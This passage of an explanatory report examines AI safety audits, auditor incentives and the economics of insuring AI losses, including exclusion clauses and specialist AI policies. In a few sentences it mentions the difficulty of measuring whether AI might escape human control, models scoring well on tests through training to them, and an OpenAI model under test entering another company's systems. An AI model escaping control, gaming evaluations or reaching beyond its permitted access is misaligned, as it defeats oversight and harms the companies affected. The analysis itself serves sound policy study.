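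Some people who do this work think safety audits are premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could check. Good scores on the available tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards, rather than relying on the private judgement of a few assessors.

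The objection applies strongly to METR's work at Anthropic, where the public saw an expert judgement without most of the evidence behind it. It applies less to Illinois, where auditors check whether a company kept its promises. They can do this without a settled science of AI risk, just as an auditor can check whether a hospital filed its incident reports without medical knowledge. But such an audit cannot show that the promises were good enough. People could easily mistake an Illinois certificate of compliance for a finding that a model is safe, and the state could reduce that risk by requiring auditors to state plainly what they did not examine.

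### When the audited company pays

Even a competent auditor may go easy on a client that can hire someone else. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

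The experiment introduced these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also depended on a second technician being able to measure the same chimney and catch a false reading, a kind of check that AI auditing mostly lacks. If two auditors disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, no measurement can settle the matter. The lesson applies best to the parts of an audit that someone else can repeat, such as running a benchmark or counting incidents.

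Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. The new body would be a nonprofit organisation whose standards need government approval, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation. The American body has a mixed record. It reported that in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected for 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many of those audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common the fault is, but the fault persists after two decades of oversight. An equivalent body for AI would also have to start with very few rules for judging an audit, whereas accounting inspectors have detailed ones.

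Changing who pays auditors addresses the incentive more directly. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, as in Gujarat, or a government could pay from taxes. Either would need a law or an agreement among rivals, and whoever controlled the fund would need to know which auditors were competent. Insurers could also commission audits, since they would bear the cost of a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues say such alternatives urgently need to be explored. In the meantime, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

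METR already works without payment from AI companies. Chan and Huamani report that it relies on donations, though the companies give it free use of their models. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic report, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research and that a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence. But donations may not cover yearly audits of every large developer, and an unpaid auditor still depends on the company for access. METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

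A legal right of access would remove some of that pressure. The Illinois act sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so from 2028 a large developer will not be able to avoid an audit by not inviting an auditor. But the developer will still hire the auditor, and could hire a different one the year after a critical report.

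## Why AI losses are hard to price

An insurer could not set a price from an audit alone, even a reliable one. If the hospital wants cover against claims from patients harmed by its scan reader or chatbot, the insurer has to predict how many claims it will pay and how large they will be. This is hard because hospitals have little experience with these systems and developers keep replacing them.

### How an insurer sets a premium

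A premium has to cover the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. It also has to cover the insurer's operating costs and leave a margin in case the estimates are wrong or claims happen to be high that year.

*premium* = (*claim frequency* × *average claim*) + *costs* + *margin for uncertainty*

Suppose the insurer expects one hospital in 50 to claim each year, at an average cost of £500,000. The expected loss is £10,000 per hospital. With £3,000 for costs and a margin of £2,000, the premium comes to £15,000. If one hospital in 25 actually claims, payouts average £20,000 per hospital and the insurer loses £8,000 a year on the average policy.

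Adding a larger margin to the premium would protect the insurer, but a hospital might go without cover or choose a cheaper rival. The cheapest insurer may be the one that underestimated the risk most, and claims from the customers it wins can bankrupt it.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied these criteria to generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. They wrote the report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank.

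| Criterion | What insurers need | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance and follow a predictable pattern | Hard to judge where nobody systematically validates the outputs |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst loss is within the insurer's means | **Fails.** Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | **Fails.** Fines and misinformation could make incidents very costly |
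| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data and very varied uses, though enough losses should occur in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers know little that the insurer does not | **Fails.** Insurers struggle to check the risks or how customers manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses and costs but remain affordable | The extra margin may be too expensive for small firms |
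| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers may hesitate to offer large sums |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

All three failures are actuarial, meaning they concern the size and predictability of losses rather than the law or the market. CSIS names loss frequency as an outright failure in one passage but average loss in another. Jia and colleagues name average loss.

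The paper also describes its assessment as subjective and says readers are likely to dispute where the lines are drawn. Average loss is probably the most debatable of the three failures. An AI system can cause expensive harm, but that does not show that the typical claim will be expensive. The hospital's most common claims may come from muddled appointment letters.

Older, narrower kinds of AI meet the same criteria better because they perform a defined task and their errors are easier to count. The hospital's scan reader is closer to this group than its chatbot is, so an insurer might reasonably offer to cover the scan reader first.

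### How many claims an insurer needs

Actuaries have a traditional rule for deciding when they have enough claims data to rely on it alone. *Credibility*, a Society of Actuaries study text, calls this amount the standard for full credibility. A common version of the rule requires enough claims to put the observed frequency within 5 per cent of the true frequency, with 90 per cent confidence.

If claims occur independently and the insurer expects *n* of them, the actual number will typically differ from *n* by about √*n*. It will fall within 1.645√*n* of the expected number about 90 per cent of the time. The rule requires this distance to be no more than 0.05*n*, which gives

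*n* = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. If these were insurance claims, they would be about a third of the required 1,082. Actuaries can still use a smaller sample by combining it with an earlier estimate. Under the square-root rule described in Open Actuarial Texts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, 362 claims would get a weight of √(362/1,082), or 58 per cent, and the earlier estimate would get the other 42 per cent. For AI, that estimate may be little better than a guess, whereas car insurers might base theirs on data from millions of drivers.

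The shortfall looks less serious when expressed as an error in the estimated claim frequency. With 362 genuine claims of one kind, the insurer could be 90 per cent confident that its estimate was within about 9 per cent of the true frequency. On the hospital's expected loss of £10,000, that is an error of about £900, well inside the £2,000 margin.

More importantly, the 362 incidents are not insurance claims. They come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect published cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. An insurer would have paid nothing for many of them. The database also over-represents English-language media and prominent cases, so it may miss the routine errors that produce most claims. An OECD monitor gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages, and its six-month average reached 326 a month in January 2026. At that rate, it would record about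 3,900 incidents a year, more than ten times as many as the database.

Neither count shows how many organisations were using AI, so neither can be used to calculate how often incidents occur. Incidents rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but if AI use doubled over the same period, the risk per user fell. An insurer could calculate a frequency from its own records, because it knows how many policies it sold, but it would still have to separate hospitals from banks and law firms. If the 362 incidents were divided evenly among ten kinds of business, the error for each would be about 27 per cent.

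The 1,082 claims are also enough only to estimate how often claims occur. To estimate their total cost as precisely, an insurer needs 1 + γ² times as many, where γ is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the insurer needs about 10,800 claims.

AI losses vary enormously in size. CSIS lists CAD 812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The four amounts average about $409 million, but only $45 million without the settlement. CSIS attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, a description that fits only loosely for a copyright dispute or a fraud by outsiders. Insurers would normally price those risks and a chatbot's bad advice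 separately, which would narrow the range of losses in each class but leave even fewer cases for estimating them.

### Claims from models no longer in use

Developers often replace an AI model within months, but an insurer may need years to collect enough claims to price its risks. If one customer in 50 claims each year, an insurer with 5,000 customers gets 100 claims a year and needs almost eleven years to reach 1,082 claims. It would need about 54,000 customers to collect that many in one year.

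Claims also arrive late. A dispute over a missed tumour may take several years to settle. By then the hospital may be using a newer version of the model that finds this kind of tumour but misses another, and it may have stopped asking a radiologist to review every scan because the new version seems so good. The old claims would then come from a different model used in a different way. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association report that changing models make it difficult even to choose the right time to underwrite the risk, which means assessing and pricing it.

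Old claims remain partly useful to an insurer after a developer releases a new model. They still show what courts award for a late cancer diagnosis, what lawyers charge and which hospitals check their software's work. An insurer can therefore learn the cost of a particular injury faster than it can learn how often the latest model will cause one.

### When many customers rely on the same model

Insurance works partly because losses average out across policyholders. A single hospital's losses are unpredictable, but the average across 10,000 hospitals changes little from year to year if their losses are unrelated. Averaging helps less when losses are correlated, meaning that many policyholders suffer them together because of a shared cause.

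Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies. The annual loss on each has the same standard deviation *s*, or spread, and any two losses have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* individual variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the spread of the average loss:

*spread of average* = *s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

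| Policies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100*s* | 0.141*s* | 0.244*s* |
| 1,000 | 0.032*s* | 0.105*s* | 0.226*s* |
| 10,000 | 0.010*s* | 0.100*s* | 0.224*s* |

If losses are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy keeps shrinking as the insurer sells more policies. With a correlation of 0.05 between losses, it can never fall below √0.05, or about 0.224, times the standard deviation of a single policy's loss. At that correlation, 10,000 policies spread the risk about as well as 20 uncorrelated ones.

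Correlation between claims makes a large difference to the hospital's premium. If each hospital has a one in 50 chance of a claim costing exactly £500,000, the spread for one policy is £70,000. Across 10,000 unrelated policies, the spread of the average loss is £700 per hospital, which the £2,000 margin easily covers. If the correlation *r* between claims is 0.05, the spread of the average loss is about £15,700 per hospital, more than the whole £15,000 premium.

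A rare and severe shared failure can produce a correlation of only 0.05. For example, in 99 years out of 100, 1.7 per cent of hospitals might claim, and in the remaining year 33 per cent might. In an ordinary year the insurer would collect £150 million in premiums and pay about £85 million in claims, but in the bad year it would pay about £1.65 billion.

Many firms now build on the same few general-purpose models, so one fault could cause losses at many of them at once. An update might make a model misread drug doses, and every hospital using that model could repeat the mistake before anyone noticed. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says that insurers cannot afford a single developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. In 2024, a faulty update to conventional software from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many of its customers at once. An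 AI fault could also lead to claims under several types of insurance, so an insurer that limited its exposure in one department might still face losses from the same fault in another.

However, customers of the same model do not always suffer losses together. A fault in reading drug doses would not affect a bank that uses the model to summarise contracts, and hospitals whose pharmacists check every dose might avoid harm. The value of 0.05 is only illustrative. To estimate the real figure, an insurer would need to know which model each customer uses, what they use it for, and who checks the results.

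### What underwriters know about their customers

Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, seldom have this information. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members on 65 ways AI might cause a loss. It received 144 responses in mid-2025, 94 per cent of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI and can trace few claims to it.

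Its members were nevertheless fairly confident. Only 18 per cent of responses rated customers' management of AI risks as inadequate. In a scenario where AI gives a professional firm's clients bad advice, a third of respondents did not know whether firms were testing their AI systems adequately, yet 89 per cent considered the firms' existing safeguards adequate. Some underwriters must therefore have approved of the safeguards without knowing whether the testing was adequate. They may have been relying on what they knew of the firms' general standards, which is reasonable but leaves the AI itself unexamined. The samples were also small, with no more than 19 responses to any scenario.

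When customers know more about their risk than their insurer does, adverse selection can make an apparently correct premium too low. Suppose half of all hospitals check their AI carefully and have a 1 per cent chance of a £500,000 claim each year, while the others are careless and have a 3 per cent chance. The expected loss is £5,000 for a careful hospital and £15,000 for a careless one, an average of £10,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge both the same. Some careful hospitals will consider this a bad deal and leave, which will raise the average loss among the rest and force the insurer to charge more. If every careful hospital leaves, the expected loss on each remaining policy is £15,000.

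Jia and colleagues found a possible sign of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people who help their companies buy insurance. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered a severe failure, were more interested in cover. This is only weak evidence, because a firm that uses AI more also has more to insure. Adverse selection also requires a difference in risk that the insurer cannot see, and an insurer that can see how much AI a firm uses can charge heavier users more.

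Moral hazard arises after the sale, when the hospital's managers may save money by having a radiologist check one scan in ten instead of all of them. The hospital keeps the saving, while the insurer pays for most of the extra missed tumours. Insurers can discourage this by making the hospital pay the first part of each claim, or by requiring radiologists to check every scan. Such a requirement works only if the insurer can find out whether the hospital complies.

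Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers should require model audits, third-party certificates and incident reports, but accredited AI assessors are still scarce. A hospital's insurer could do its own inspection of the AI system, as Hartford Steam Boiler did with boilers, but it would need access to the model and staff who know how to test it.

### How insurers cope with thin data

Insurers have often covered new risks before they had good data. The Hartford company did so with boilers, and it stayed in business long enough to learn from its claims. In the Geneva Association report, Paul Lloyd of the insurer AIA Group describes a similar start for cyber insurance. The first policies, in the late 1990s, covered only a narrow set of losses and had very low limits, and insurers broadened them as they gained experience. Lloyd argues that with AI, too, the industry "cannot afford to wait for perfect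 data".

AI may also be less unusual than it seems. The Lloyd's Market Association suggests that a professional firm's reliance on AI may resemble its reliance on junior staff, who also make mistakes in tax calculations and legal research. An insurer that already covers those mistakes can use its existing claims to start pricing AI errors, though AI may repeat an error on a much larger scale. Respondents were only modestly concerned about the scenarios the association analysed, but they expected the risks to grow.

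Limiting the sum insured works well against large and erratic individual losses. If an insurer had covered all four of CSIS's examples with a limit of $1 million each, it would have paid an average of about $750,000. Without the Anthropic settlement, the average would have been $667,000, a far smaller change than the fall from $409 million to $45 million in the average loss without a limit. As long as claims stay independent, a limit therefore largely deals with two of the failures that Jia and colleagues identify, those concerning the maximum possible loss and the average loss. The customer bears any loss above the limit.

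Charging more helps when an insurer is unsure how often claims will occur. In the hospital example, a premium of £25,000 would leave the insurer a small surplus even if claims were twice as common as expected. But a high price also drives away careful customers first, which makes adverse selection worse, and small firms may not be able to pay it. In a survey by Jia and colleagues, fewer than 40 per cent of the smallest firms said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for cover, compared with over 70 per cent of medium and large firms. Even these answers may be too optimistic, because the researchers found the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high.

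Experience also reduces the information problem. After a few years, an insurer can see which hospitals claim most often, raise their premiums and ask better questions when they renew. This works best for frequent, modest losses that appear quickly, such as errors in letters. It works less well for missed tumours, because the hospital may have changed its software several times before the claims arrive.

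None of these methods deals well with correlated losses. Insurers can learn little from ordinary claims about a failure that happens once in a hundred years, and an insurer with 20 years of records would have an 82 per cent chance of never having seen one. Jia and colleagues recommend simulations to make up for missing data, but the modeller still has to assume how often a shared fault occurs and how many customers it affects. Fitch still faced this problem with fifty years of boiler records.

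An insurer can still protect itself by limiting its total payout. Suppose it can afford £200 million in claims in the bad year, when a third of its hospitals claim. It could sell about 1,200 policies with a £500,000 limit instead of 10,000, or keep all 10,000 customers and cut the limit to about £60,000. Either choice keeps the insurer solvent but leaves hospitals and their patients with most of the cost of a shared failure.

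## How insurers have responded, and whether insurance can regulate AI

Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover any AI losses. Since 2025 many American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to do so, and most have received it. Far fewer insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Some researchers hope that insurers will make businesses use AI carefully long before any legislature does.

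### From silent cover to exclusion

Most businesses with insurance against AI losses have it by accident. A typical liability policy promises to pay if the customer's business injures somebody, and doesn't mention AI. If a furniture shop publishes AI-written assembly instructions and a buyer loses a finger following them, the insurer may have to pay, although it never charged for that risk. Such unpriced, unmentioned cover is called silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that silent cover made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover and gains if people worry about silent cover. The other authors include staff of large insurers, brokers and AI developers.

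Customers can't rely on silent cover either, because they may not learn what a policy covers until they are in court. CSIS cites a February 2026 ruling in which a Delaware judge found that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares insurers' position on AI with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when they found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers first excluded those losses, then sold separate cyber policies. They have now begun the first of these steps, exclusion, for AI.

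The main tool is a standard clause called CG 40 47. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes policy wording for American insurers, drafted it. The office is unrelated to ISO, the international standards organisation. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add the clause to general liability policies, which most businesses buy against claims from customers and the public. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising out of generative AI. There are also two narrower versions. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes it only for injury and damage from products and completed work.

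The words "arising out of" make the clause broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

The definition of generative AI is also broad. It covers any model trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I", an association of American insurance agents. The hospital's chatbot clearly fits. Its scan reader might too, since a mark on a scan is arguably a response, though few engineers would call the product generative. Hospitals normally buy malpractice insurance separately, so CG 40 47 alone would not remove cover for a misdiagnosis.

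The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed broader wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. CSIS points out that a claimant's lawyer could therefore leave a company without cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

AI exclusions may have a smaller effect in practice. Courts usually read exclusions narrowly, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, and an insurer may still have to defend a customer when a lawsuit mixes AI with other allegations. Claimants also have good reason to leave AI out of a complaint, because a defendant whose insurance covers the claim is more likely to be able to pay.

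### How many exclusions are in use

CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions. It cites a report by The Information that state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests by April 2026. Approval lets insurers use an exclusion but does not require them to. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, filed for one but says it has no current plans to apply it.

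The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. It found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 (58 per cent) were already in force (Rosanes, 2026). A year earlier there had been none. But these are records of wording that insurers are permitted to use, and nobody has published the number of policies that contain it. If each form in each state counts as one record, an insurer that filed all three Verisk forms in 49 states and the District of Columbia would account for 150 records, so 16 such insurers could account for every record in force. The count therefore doesn't support the headline of Rosanes's article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

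The number of policies will become clearer as customers renew, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting another set of exclusions for AI agents.

Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding AI. The insurer QBE, for instance, still pays when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. This approach is harder to apply to agents because many cyber policies are written for intruders who lack permission, while a company may deliberately give an agent access to its network. Insurers also wrote their policies without anticipating events like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test entered the systems of another company,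 Hugging Face.

Brokers, who are paid to arrange cover, dislike broad exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. This objection is sound, whatever Marsh's interest. If a hospital uses AI to write letters, plan rotas and order supplies, an insurer could connect almost any accident there with AI, and the two would have to argue over how close the connection was.

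### Policies written for AI

Specialist policies differ most in the event that triggers payment. Under aiSure, which Munich Re has sold since 2018, the insurer and the customer agree on a target for a model, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the model does worse. Munich Re first evaluates the model, as it did for a mortgage-screening tool it now covers. For the hospital's scan reader, the target might be to find nine in ten tumours. Munich Re would pay without a patient having to sue, but someone would first have to establish how many tumours the system had missed, which could take a year or more.

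Testudo, which began selling AI cover to medium and large companies in January 2026, pays when someone brings a legal claim. Its policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims made during the policy period. This suits an insurer with little data, because it soon knows how many claims it faces for each year. A hospital that let such a policy lapse would have no cover if a patient sued three years later over a tumour missed while the policy was in force.

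Armilla covers poor AI performance, false output and breaches of regulation, with a limit of $25 million per customer. It writes the policies on behalf of other insurers, including Chaucer and Axis Capital at Lloyd's, which provide the money. In June 2026, CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing types of insurance.

AIUC offers the highest limit of the group, $50 million, and requires the most thorough inspection. Fortune (2025) described AIUC's plan, at its launch, to build insurance, audits and certification together. Customers must first be certified under AIUC-1, the company's own standard for AI agents. They have to reach set scores in tests that outside assessors repeat every quarter. ISO/IEC 42001, by comparison, requires reliability testing but sets no scores. AIUC revises its standard quarterly, slightly more often than METR's time horizon doubles. The weakness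 of this arrangement is that AIUC can win more customers by making its standard easier to meet. It would lose money on large claims if it did, but perhaps only years later.

For many businesses, these products don't replace the coverage that the exclusions remove. The insurer AXA XL added an AI extension to its cyber policy in 2024 for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but it doesn't cover users of outside services such as ChatGPT, so it probably wouldn't cover the hospital's chatbot. For small contractors, Rosanes found no replacement that was "admitted", meaning sold under ordinary state regulation. When insurers excluded cyber losses, by contrast, separate cyber policies were already on sale. A business may also need several policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, finds that insurers are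 dividing the market by type of loss, with some covering poor model performance and others copyright claims or deepfakes.

Even the specialists avoid the shared failures that worry insurers most. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with a fault at an upstream model provider, because three providers account for over 80 per cent of the market. The hospital would then be uninsured against a fault that might affect every hospital at once. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the hospital's own settings caused the chatbot to give a wrong dose.

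### Cover for frontier developers

A limit of $50 million is far less than frontier developers may owe. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and Anthropic is paying it from its own funds. The comparison is rough, because the figures are for different companies and OpenAI's policy might not cover copyright claims. But OpenAI also faces large lawsuits, including copyright claims by the New York Times and a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

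Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive can make it easier to set money aside and buy reinsurance, but the parent company still bears every loss unless outside reinsurers take part of the risk. Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe business customers, which leaves many losses with deployers.

Insurers therefore have little influence over the companies whose models could cause the largest losses. Many businesses refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so a small software firm without insurance may lose its customers, but a frontier developer can raise billions from investors and keep operating uninsured.

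Compulsory insurance would change this. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and strict liability for some harms, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends a narrow and deep mandate for frontier AI over a broad and shallow one. These proposals may be sensible, but they all need legislation, which would lose much of the speed that makes insurance attractive as a regulator. Legislators would also have to find insurers willing to sell the cover.

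### Whether insurers can discipline a technology sooner than the law

An insurer can change its conditions at the next renewal without a vote, and it loses money if the conditions don't work. CSIS argues that this made insurers the de facto regulators of American cybersecurity. Congress debated the subject from the mid-1990s but passed only narrow laws, while underwriters decided in practice what protection a company needed.

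Medicine provides an encouraging precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers began to pool confidential claims files and study what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many experts give the claims project much of the credit, though other medical advances probably helped. The project worked because insurers had many similar cases to compare and could tell doctors exactly what to change, but the improvement still took about two decades.

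Cyber insurance is the closer parallel, and its record is worse. The dates below come from CSIS and from Trout and colleagues.

| Period | What happened in cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Insurers sell the first narrow policies |
| 2000s and 2010s | Standard clauses remove cyber losses from general liability policies, and a specialist market grows |
| 2013–2017 | Breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax provide loss data |
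| Late 2010s | Separate cyber insurance becomes an established product |
| 2020–2021 | Ransomware losses cause a sharp rise in premiums |
| 2021 | Large insurers begin pooling their data |

In a 2025 study, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff drew lessons for AI from the history of cyber insurance. As CSIS summarises it, they concluded that cyber insurers priced risk but did little to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and enforced them unevenly. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

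Trout and colleagues are less harsh. They credit cyber insurers with agreeing on basic precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, but think the ransomware surge might have been smaller if insurers had insisted on it earlier. Both accounts suggest that when insurers compete hard for business, a strict one loses customers to a rival that asks fewer questions, so insurers tend to become strict only after heavy losses. AI insurers will face the same competitive pressure.

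CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they could not see inside their customers' systems and did not share data, and that governments could fix both problems for AI. Governments could plausibly improve insurers' information, but better information doesn't stop insurers from undercutting one another. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed independent verifiers of AI, funded the CSIS study, which recommends such verifiers.

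AI insurers can't simply copy the precautions that cyber insurers eventually settled on. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber precaution would have helped in 329 of them (92 per cent). For example, multi-factor authentication can confirm that a doctor is using the hospital's chatbot, but not that the dose it suggests is right. The percentage rests on the judgement of one person with a commercial interest in the subject, but it is hard to dispute that cyber precautions aren't enough for AI.

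Exclusions do even less than lax conditions to make customers careful. Under a blanket exclusion, a hospital that checks every AI output loses the same cover as one that checks nothing, so neither can earn a discount by taking care. An uninsured hospital has to pay for its own mistakes, which should make it more cautious, but only if its managers know it is uninsured. Kenneally says many companies have lost AI cover without noticing.

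### Whether fears about insurability are exaggerated

CSIS warns that, in the worst case, a lack of insurance could bring the AI boom to a "screeching halt". Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two prominent insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that concerns about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they note that existing policies pay some AI claims and expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk.

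Much of the recent evidence supports them. CFC, AIUC and other companies began selling explicit AI cover without government help, and cyber insurers are mostly keeping AI in their policies. Doyle said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. That growth came before the standard exclusions took effect, so it doesn't rule out a later slowdown, but there is no good sign of one yet.

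AI may also be getting safer per use. Trout and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025 their index of incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year and their index of usage by about 350 per cent. Over the two years, incidents grew about 4-fold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different kinds of harm. They also think the worst individual losses are growing, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

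One widely cited sign that insurers are retreating is weaker than it looks. The Geneva Association's report includes a table, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Most would be excluded without AI as well, because each type of insurance covers only a few kinds of loss. Employment policies, for example, don't cover patent disputes. More worryingly, the table lists cover for bodily injury and property damage as available under general liability insurance, but CG 40 47 now allows insurers to remove it.

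Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary claims against businesses large enough to buy specialist cover. Their argument is less reassuring for a small contractor in 2027, because the cyber insurance market they cite took about twenty years to mature. It is weakest for failures that affect thousands of customers at once, which the new policies largely do not cover.

### Proposed repairs

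CSIS, like Trout and colleagues, wants a shared database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year, mostly about mistakes that nearly caused an accident. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report gain some protection from punishment. CSIS would also require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, despite their doubts about insurers, also want regulators to require standardised incident data.

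Such a database would help people learn why AI systems fail. It would do less for pricing than CSIS suggests, because voluntary reports, like the incident counts already available, can't show how often failures happen. Some failures would go unreported because, as Trout and colleagues note, an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers. Pooled insurance claims, as in the anaesthesia project, would be more useful for pricing, because insurers know how many policies they issued and can calculate how often claims occur. American competition law allows insurers to share claims data, but many prefer to keep it from rivals.

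Requiring insurers to state whether each policy covers AI would be quicker to introduce, because it needs no loss data. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to do this for cyber losses, and the rule took effect in stages from January 2020. Both CSIS and Trout et al. recommend the same for AI. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, as some did with cyber, but a hospital that uses AI would at least know before an accident that its policy excluded AI and could look for other cover. The rule would need to define AI losses narrowly. Otherwise an insurer could exclude AI and then dispute nearly every claim from a business that uses it.

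The largest losses may need public money. The United States has supported nuclear insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator first relies on private insurance, then all operators share the cost of a larger accident, and the government backs both layers. Britain created Pool Re, a terrorism insurance scheme, in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States passed its Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. For AI, Trout and colleagues outline a first layer of about $500 million in private insurance, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars for losses above that.

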